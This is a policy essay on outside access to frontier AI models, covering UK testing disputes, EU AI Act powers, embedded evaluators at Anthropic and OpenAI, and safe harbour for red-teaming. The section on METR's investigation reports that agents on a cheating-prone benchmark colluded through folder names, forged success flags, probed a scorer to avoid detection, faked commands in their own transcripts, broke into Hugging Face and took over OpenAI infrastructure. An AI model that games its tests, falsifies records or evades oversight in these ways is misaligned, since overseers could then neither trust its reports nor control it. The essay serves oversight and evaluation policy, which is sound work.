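Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations at the start of September. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without submitting it to the British institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad "as quickly as possible". The British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

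In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) described a fear among some people in Britain of a more lasting change, in which only the US government would review frontier models.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported two days later that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026) applied that report to these three models in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

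The American government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. A senior official added that the developers were American and that Washington followed the same policy with "every new frontier model". The first reason makes some sense, because a model that finds thousands of flaws gives whoever has it first an advantage, and a government would rather repair its own networks before the model spreads.

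It is odd to draw that line at the British institute, though, because it belongs to a close ally, works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and was only asking for models that the companies were about to sell or had already given to American firms. The claim about "every new frontier model" is also hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, around the time of its release. American officials may have finished with that model first, or they may have applied the policy unevenly.

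The institute itself provided a better argument for caution. Between late July and late September, it disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. It later traced the case to Mythos 5. Government testers can therefore lose control of a model just as developers can. The institute published an account, tightened its security and listed the work still to do. Denying it access to models would remove one place where an accident could happen, but companies and American agencies would still run similar tests, with one fewer outside check.

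The dispute ended in October, at least for now. On the 11th, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Reuters reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) that developers could again share unreleased models with the institute, although neither the companies nor Trump's representatives commented. Butcher credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), and says it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

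Reports differ on whether Washington issued an order or made a request. This made little difference to the institute, which had no right of its own to assert against either. It regained access through a minister's persuasion, and the same administration or a later one could withdraw that access again.

### What a few days of access produced

A month after the reversal, OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The testers had it from 10 to 13 November, with its cyber safeguards switched off. They tested it on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Earlier simulations contained a weak route for a model to find, but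 this one did not.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never succeeded | – | – |

Twelve runs is a small sample, but because all of them succeeded, they put a rough lower bound on the success rate. If the true success rate were p, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be p¹². That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.78, so the result is hard to reconcile with a success rate much below 78% under the same conditions.

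Those conditions favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The safeguards were also off, so the test could not show what a customer could get the public version to do. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes the same limitation.

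The access was still useful because it gave outsiders independent evidence for OpenAI's own rating of the model's cyber capability as "Critical". Testers with an ordinary account could not have gathered that evidence. The National Cyber Security Centre used the result to urge organisations to reassess their defences. The institute also learned that its hardest test was already too easy for the newest models, much sooner than its head, Henry de Zoete, had expected.

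The arrangement is limited, however, because the institute could give OpenAI its findings but could not make the company delay the release. OpenAI launched the model in mid-November, soon after the tests ended, and the institute published its results on 1 December. Anyone outside OpenAI and the government who wanted to argue against the release had none of its results to cite until the model was on sale. The public also can't yet tell whether rivals' models are as dangerous, because the institute has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. It hopes to test other companies' models later.

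### Compulsory access in the European Union

The EU's AI Act instead imposes legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the companies are based. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this only if the company's documents have not given it enough information to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a *systemic risk*, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely across the EU. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including the source code.

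A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €40 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order the company to withdraw it, which no British official can do.

| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basis for access** | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, with export controls in the background | Law |
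| **Before release?** | Yes, if the developer agrees and Washington doesn't object | Yes, if the developer agrees | Disputed |
| **If a company refuses** | No penalty | No fine for refusing a test | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| **Power over release** | None | Can restrict foreign users | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

Under the Act, a developer assesses its own model and releases it without waiting for approval, unlike a company with a new medicine. If something looks wrong, the developer answers to the Commission.

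Most of the detail on outside testing is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

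Under that chapter, a company with a model that poses systemic risk must run its own tests and also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The company can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched for suitable evaluators and found none. After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

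This is much firmer than the heavily qualified promise in the Paris Call. But the company still chooses the evaluators, and it is the first to judge whether a new model is "similarly safe". If it wrongly assumes that a model poses no new danger, the evaluation that would have found the danger might never happen. Britain also had GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days, well short of the code's 20 working days. Four days is enough for an automated test that takes hours to run, but not for a study in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with a model's help.

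### Does the law reach a model still in testing?

Formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI may soon show how far the Commission's powers extend. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open them as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In October, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

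The same article reports that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts this testing outside the law. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI models before a company places them on the market. Legislators wanted laboratories to be able to experiment without filling in forms for every prototype. On a plain reading, the exemption covers an agent's escape during an internal evaluation of an unreleased model.

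The Commission has two replies. First, Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Including development would have little effect if the duty began only at release. Second, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a break-in at another company's servers takes place in those conditions.

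The second reply is weaker than it sounds, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an escape is an accident. The first reply is stronger, at least for a model that the company later sells in Europe, since the company's duties would then plausibly cover the risks it ran while building the model. The law is much harder to apply to a model that is never sold there. No court has ruled on any of these questions.

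If the lawyers are right, the EU can compel access to a model once customers have it, but before then can only request it, as Britain does. The EU's law, the strongest access law any government has passed, would then not cover the summer's escapes.

American policy could limit the Commission's access to models even if the Commission wins the argument. If the Commission demands access to a model while an American order like June's bars foreign nationals from using it, the developer would have to defy one of them or stop selling the model in Europe. The Commission's power depends on companies wanting the European market, and a company under orders from Washington may not be free to choose that market.

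### What can a country without a leading AI company obtain?

Britain is close to being such a country. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and the other developers that matter most to the institute are American too. Britain gained access by making itself useful to these companies, spending heavily, hiring good researchers early and offering free testing. Few countries could afford to do the same, and it did not protect even Britain in September.

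Open-weight models are easier to get because governments don't need permission. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. In another study, the AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

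A country that tests the best open model therefore learns roughly what the closed models could do half a year earlier. The results come too late to warn anyone about the closed models, but they help with defence because criminals can download the open model's weights. The institute cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps in ability after the same delay.

Such a country can also borrow testing methods. Britain has published its testing software, Inspect, and many ready-made evaluations, which a small team can run on any model it can access. Australia agreed with Britain in May 2026 to work on best practice in evaluation and to share research findings, and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety with Britain a month later. These partnerships offer useful knowledge and contacts, but neither announcement includes a promise of access to unreleased models.

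Countries could get more access to models by acting together. The EU can threaten a fine because its 27 members form a market that companies don't want to lose, whereas a developer could leave a small country's market with little loss. Other regional groups could make access to a model, or at least to its test results, a condition of public contracts.

Asking for test results is probably more realistic than asking for access to the models. A health ministry deciding whether to connect a new model to hospital records needs to know what the British or American testers found, preferably before it signs the contract, but it doesn't need the weights or a team of hackers. Governments at Bletchley planned to share results with the countries where a model would be used, which would not require developers to give anyone new access to their models.

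## How independent are evaluators who work inside AI companies?

Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can publish unfavourable conclusions, but the companies can remove much of the supporting evidence. Anthropic gives six staff members from the non-profit METR nearly the same access as its own risk assessors. OpenAI has admitted four organisations on narrower terms and decides whether they can see more. No law requires either company to keep the evaluators. Critics also say that many evaluators share donors and former employers with the industry they examine.

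### Two promises in September

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company, with access to its systems, documents and staff. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman then promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, as NPR reports. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedding outside organisations.

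Until then, evaluators had mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on things a test of the model can't show, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs and how staff respond to an alert.

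Apollo would gain work if companies embedded more evaluators, but the events of the summer support its argument. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing, and Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies' systems during tests that ran without the monitoring used on public versions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI concluded that the public can't rely on developers alone to say how safe their models are.

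### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, published the letter with more than a hundred signatures that set out minimum conditions for embedding. There are five:

1. Evaluators should be independent. A company should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
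2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board promptly and without anyone filtering the message, and to publish both findings and evidence. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
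4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments. This covers systems, data, tools, offices and candid one-to-one conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

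The third condition is less strict than it looks, because almost anything informative about how a company builds its models counts as intellectual property. A company could comply with the letter and still remove most of the interesting evidence. The demand for a time limit matters more, because a training secret may be worth little to rivals after a year or two, and the public could then check what the evaluators saw. But the letter doesn't suggest how long a redaction should last.

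The signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. AI companies later engaged all three organisations. Their staff have an interest in wider access, though the rules on ownership and pay would bind their employers.

### What Anthropic agreed to

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way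 to fund them.

Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic presents that experience as an advantage, since Accenture knows how firms use AI in practice. But if that work includes significant business with Anthropic, it would disqualify Accenture under the letter's criteria.

The arrangement with METR is closer to what the letter describes. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic also said it was working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

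Anthropic also gave up the veto it had held over an earlier METR review of part of its August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic didn't use that veto and made no redactions, but readers had to take METR's word that the possibility of a veto had not influenced the text. Under the new terms, METR can publish its conclusions even if Anthropic dislikes them (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), though Anthropic can still require redactions of sensitive material (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

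The first results came on 5 November and show both the value and the limits of this access. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2", and METR could also read the private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

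METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more consequential point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator afraid of losing its place inside Anthropic might not have disclosed that view.

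The public can't check who was right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material. A second opinion would help most with evidence like this, but outside scientists can't give one without seeing it.

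### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI moved more slowly. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), on 22 September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about the company's own conduct.

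On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations that had signed agreements. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. It has also preliminarily agreed to another test of the company's monitoring systems. Goodfire will examine models' internal activity during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings. Apollo and Transluce have the most detailed public terms, which the table compares with METR's work at both companies.

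| Arrangement | Scope | Length and payment | What the evaluator may publish | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic, earlier review** | One section of the internal August risk report | A light review; METR's standard policy is to take no payment | Its review, with Anthropic's consent | Anything, including the whole review |
| **METR at Anthropic, from October** | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up research | Six staff; no payment under the same policy | Its conclusions about risk, and whether they depended on redacted evidence | Any non-public information |
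| **METR at OpenAI, August** | Seven questions about the Hugging Face break-in | Six days on site; no payment, but about $400,000 of free model use | Its findings and the terms of its work | Any non-public information |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six staff for four months | Two reports, with methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
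| **Transluce at OpenAI** | How well internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; no payment | A report under its own editorial control, including which requests for access OpenAI refused | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI meets some of the letter's conditions. It has admitted several organisations with different skills, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes two ways for Transluce to reach the board. Disputes can go from Transluce's contact at OpenAI to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will get the full, unredacted findings.

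Transluce will see a handful of OpenAI's models, their raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many transcripts, but it says this is not comparable to employee-level access. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, which lets it screen for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI has some reason to be careful. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed METR's systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

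The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because embedding evaluators was supposed to reveal what happens inside a company before release. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, the board's committee would learn of it but the public would not.

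Conversations with staff are the other weak point. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says the team skipped a safety check, for example, Apollo can check whether the record is missing or ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI declines and Apollo has no independent evidence, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such restrictions "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

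Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees help evaluators find what they have missed. Evaluators who see only the files they request need to know in advance what to request.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but he argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. To Mowshowitz, this looked like a retreat. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

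In response to criticism, OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce expects to complete a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, which supports OpenAI's account of the current work as a first step. A cautious pilot is reasonable for work this new, but Altman promised employee-like access without mentioning a pilot, and Anthropic gave METR close to that level of access within weeks of making the same promise.

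### What six days inside OpenAI revealed

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, published in August, is the fullest example so far of what evaluators can learn by working inside a company. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI during three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

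Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used these records to reconstruct how the attack began. OpenAI had given the agents a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", data that proves success. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into that way, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

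Each agent was supposed to work alone, but all of them installed software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of others there. They began leaving messages in folder names. One agent then took charge and handed out hundreds of assignments. Within hours the agents had worked out how to forge the flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they went to Hugging Face for clues about it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

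The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, all of them small experiments. This matters to anyone who plans to supervise agents by reading their logs, and it would have been hard to discover without the raw transcripts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found METR's report far more revealing than OpenAI's own technical report, which mostly confirmed what he already knew.

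The repeat visits also gave the investigators fuller records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader, overlapping set of 1,196. To judge how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to find the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An evaluator who accepted the first batch would have studied only the agents that OpenAI's search picked out.

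OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's handling of the affair. The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and closed it to its own researchers as well. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain much of what happened, but the cause was outside the agreed scope.

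The investigators also relied on AI to read most of the material, since many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attacking agents. In one case, its summary of an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they could not rule it out.

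Before the report appeared, METR had listed what a thorough inquiry into such an incident would need. According to The Decoder, this includes running every model involved, reproducing the behaviour in similar situations, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for earlier cases. At OpenAI, the investigators got the transcripts and the interviews. They could therefore establish what the agents did and much of the agents' reasoning, but had little evidence about why OpenAI's training had led to this behaviour.

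The report's most direct evidence on independence is a footnote in which Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were conscious that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this concern affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions, and there is no sign that they hid anything important, but every invited evaluator faces the same pressure and few would acknowledge it in writing.

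### Does access produce evidence?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published soon after the September promises, asks how to ensure that outsiders' access to company operations yields useful results. The distinction in the title matters because an evaluator might spend months in a company's office and form a well-informed impression that is of limited use to a regulator who has to defend a decision. When Anthropic announced its arrangement, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

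*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) develops the argument from an evaluator's perspective. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, though she was giving her own views. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because an auditor needs a definite claim to check and an accepted way of checking it. AI companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that anyone could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk. Even a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

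She argues that if evaluators must rely on judgment for now, the evidence has to be public so that other researchers can dispute the judgment and develop standards. METR wrote its report on Anthropic in good faith and had excellent access, but the report was a poor substitute for openness because it gave readers a few people's verdict and no way to test it.

Anthropic's answer is to give a trusted few deep access to information it considers too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. That is a fair way to handle secrets, but it makes the choice of who gets access very important. The letter's second condition would help. If three organisations independent of one another read the same confidential evidence and published separate conclusions, readers could at least see whether those conclusions agreed.

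Some questions also need much less judgment than others. In October METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI can check whether an attack works by reproducing it, then fix the vulnerability and ask the evaluators to try again, so access leads fairly directly to evidence.

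### Who funds the evaluators?

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the evaluators are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces money and staff through the AI Evaluator Forum's member organisations. Many grew on donations linked to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good and has long worried about AI. Some of the billionaires behind those donations also invested in AI companies, and people move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that assess oil companies.

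His second article, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines AEF-1, the forum's 19-page standard for independent evaluations. It includes a checklist on which evaluators record their terms and conflicts. He finds several gaps:

- The question about employment covers only people who work for the company, or a direct competitor, at the time of the evaluation. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No". The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks about competing interests over the previous 48 months.
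- The standard bars the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator, but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, the standard requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't prevent the arrangement.
- Donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- An evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited back, and the standard can't address that.

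Evaluators can answer some of these concerns. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not depend on any one developer's money. Bak-Coleman knew about the job talks because METR had disclosed them. AEF-1 also requires disclosure of relevant conflicts, including those not specifically covered by the checklist. People who know how to test frontier models often learned at companies that build them, so a ban on all past ties would exclude many of the most competent evaluators.

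The funding could also bias evaluators in the opposite direction from the one Bak-Coleman emphasises. Donors who give because they fear a catastrophe may prefer organisations that find signs of one. Possible bias in either direction is a reason to make the underlying evidence public, though it doesn't show that a particular finding is wrong.

The forum could easily close his gaps on employment by adding questions about the past few years and about job offers, and by requiring anyone negotiating with a company to step aside from assessing it. OpenAI's own protocols already cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. The hope of a future invitation is a much harder problem, as METR's footnote about its OpenAI investigation suggests. An evaluator can disclose that hope but can't remove it while the company decides whom to invite.

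### Could they work like nuclear inspectors?

Bak-Coleman notes that embedded evaluators are modeled on the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating plant. Federal rules require the owner to give them office space and unfettered access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, which is roughly what Altman promised in the AI industry.

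Evaluators inside AI companies resemble nuclear plant inspectors only in their access. A plant's owner can't choose its inspectors, set their questions, dismiss them or edit their reports. If the inspectors find a serious violation, their agency can fine the owner or order the reactor to shut down. METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion about Anthropic, and Transluce can take a complaint to a committee of OpenAI's board, but neither can stop a training run.

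Resident inspectors draw government salaries, but the industry covers most of the agency's budget through compulsory fees. This funding does less harm to the inspectors' independence because an owner can't withhold it after a critical report. Governments could fund AI evaluators in the same way, by charging every frontier developer a fee and having a public body assign evaluators to companies. That would protect evaluators' independence better than relying on donations from people with stakes in the companies or on a contract that the company can decline to renew.

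Legal powers would not solve everything. Nuclear inspectors check a plant against detailed rules refined over decades, but AI inspectors would have few agreed standards to enforce. Regulators can also give way to the companies they supervise. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel while inspectors were stationed at the site. The agency's inspector general later found that it had let the plant postpone a safety inspection largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

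Lawmakers could set the terms on which evaluators work inside AI companies before anyone agrees on safety standards. They could decide who selects the evaluators, what a company may redact and for how long, and whether the evaluators may return after an unfavourable report. Anthropic and OpenAI currently settle all of these terms in private agreements, and an evaluator that finds them too restrictive can only decline the work.

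## Should more scientists get access to the most advanced models?

Most researchers will never work inside an AI company, so what they can do depends on companies' terms of service and on which models they sell. Those who study safety want a promise that companies won't ban or sue them for testing public products, and companies could keep that promise with little difficulty. Giving scientists in other fields access to the strongest models is riskier, because a model that would help most in biology or cybersecurity could also do the most harm there. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models to themselves. An independent reviewer could check applicants' identities and plans, but couldn't check how they eventually use the model's answers.

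### Testing a model can break the rules

A company's usage policy prohibits customers from doing things such as asking its models for help with a weapon or trying to get past the safeguards. Researchers have to try these things to test whether the safeguards work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this research in their terms of service and could close a researcher's account for it without giving a reason.

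They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In one case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when a company also blocks the old credit card and email address. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

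Researchers in the United States also have to consider two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who bypasses technical protections. It is unclear whether a cleverly worded prompt violates either law. But when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. That argument alone might lead a cautious university lawyer to advise against a project.

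According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers respond by choosing milder tests, sharing results only with close contacts or waiting for somebody else to go first. The team based this on conversations with people who already did such work, so it could not estimate how many others had given up.

Researchers also lose access when a company withdraws a model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in about 100 papers. After complaints, it kept the model available to approved researchers. Peer review often takes longer than a company keeps a model available, so by the time a paper appears, people outside the company may be unable to repeat the experiment.

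### What a safe harbour would promise

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a model in good faith under stated rules. Longpre and colleagues split it into a legal part and a technical part.

Under the legal part, a company would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive the terms of service that forbid it, and make no claim under either of the two American laws. Researchers would have to test only the systems the company had listed, leave other people's data alone and report any flaw promptly. They would then keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

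Researchers would not have to apply in advance, because the protection depends on what they do rather than who they are. Criminals would gain little from the protection, since anyone who claimed it might have to justify their conduct in court. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, a power Meta and Anthropic both reserved for themselves in 2024. OpenAI extended its own promise to academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal, which suggests companies can make this change quickly when they want to.

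However, a company can't protect anyone from prosecution. Getting an image generator to produce illegal pictures may be a crime even if the purpose is to test its filters, and only a government can make an exception.

The technical part deals with account bans, which a promise not to sue would not prevent. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to handle them. A trusted university or non-profit could approve researchers and give them access keys that the company could trace to that organisation, which would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could keep suspending accounts as it does now, but give reasons, hear appeals and restore the accounts of people who had acted in good faith.

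The appeals route requires less of a company but leaves a researcher locked out while someone reads the appeal. Prior approval avoids that, but a small university might not want to take responsibility for every prompt its staff write, and a company could still play favourites by choosing which universities to work with.

Under either version, researchers would get only the product that customers already have. They could not examine a model still in training or one that the company never sells. This also makes it hard for the company to justify refusing them, because any customer can attack the same product without promising to report what they find.

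### Where should a flaw report go?

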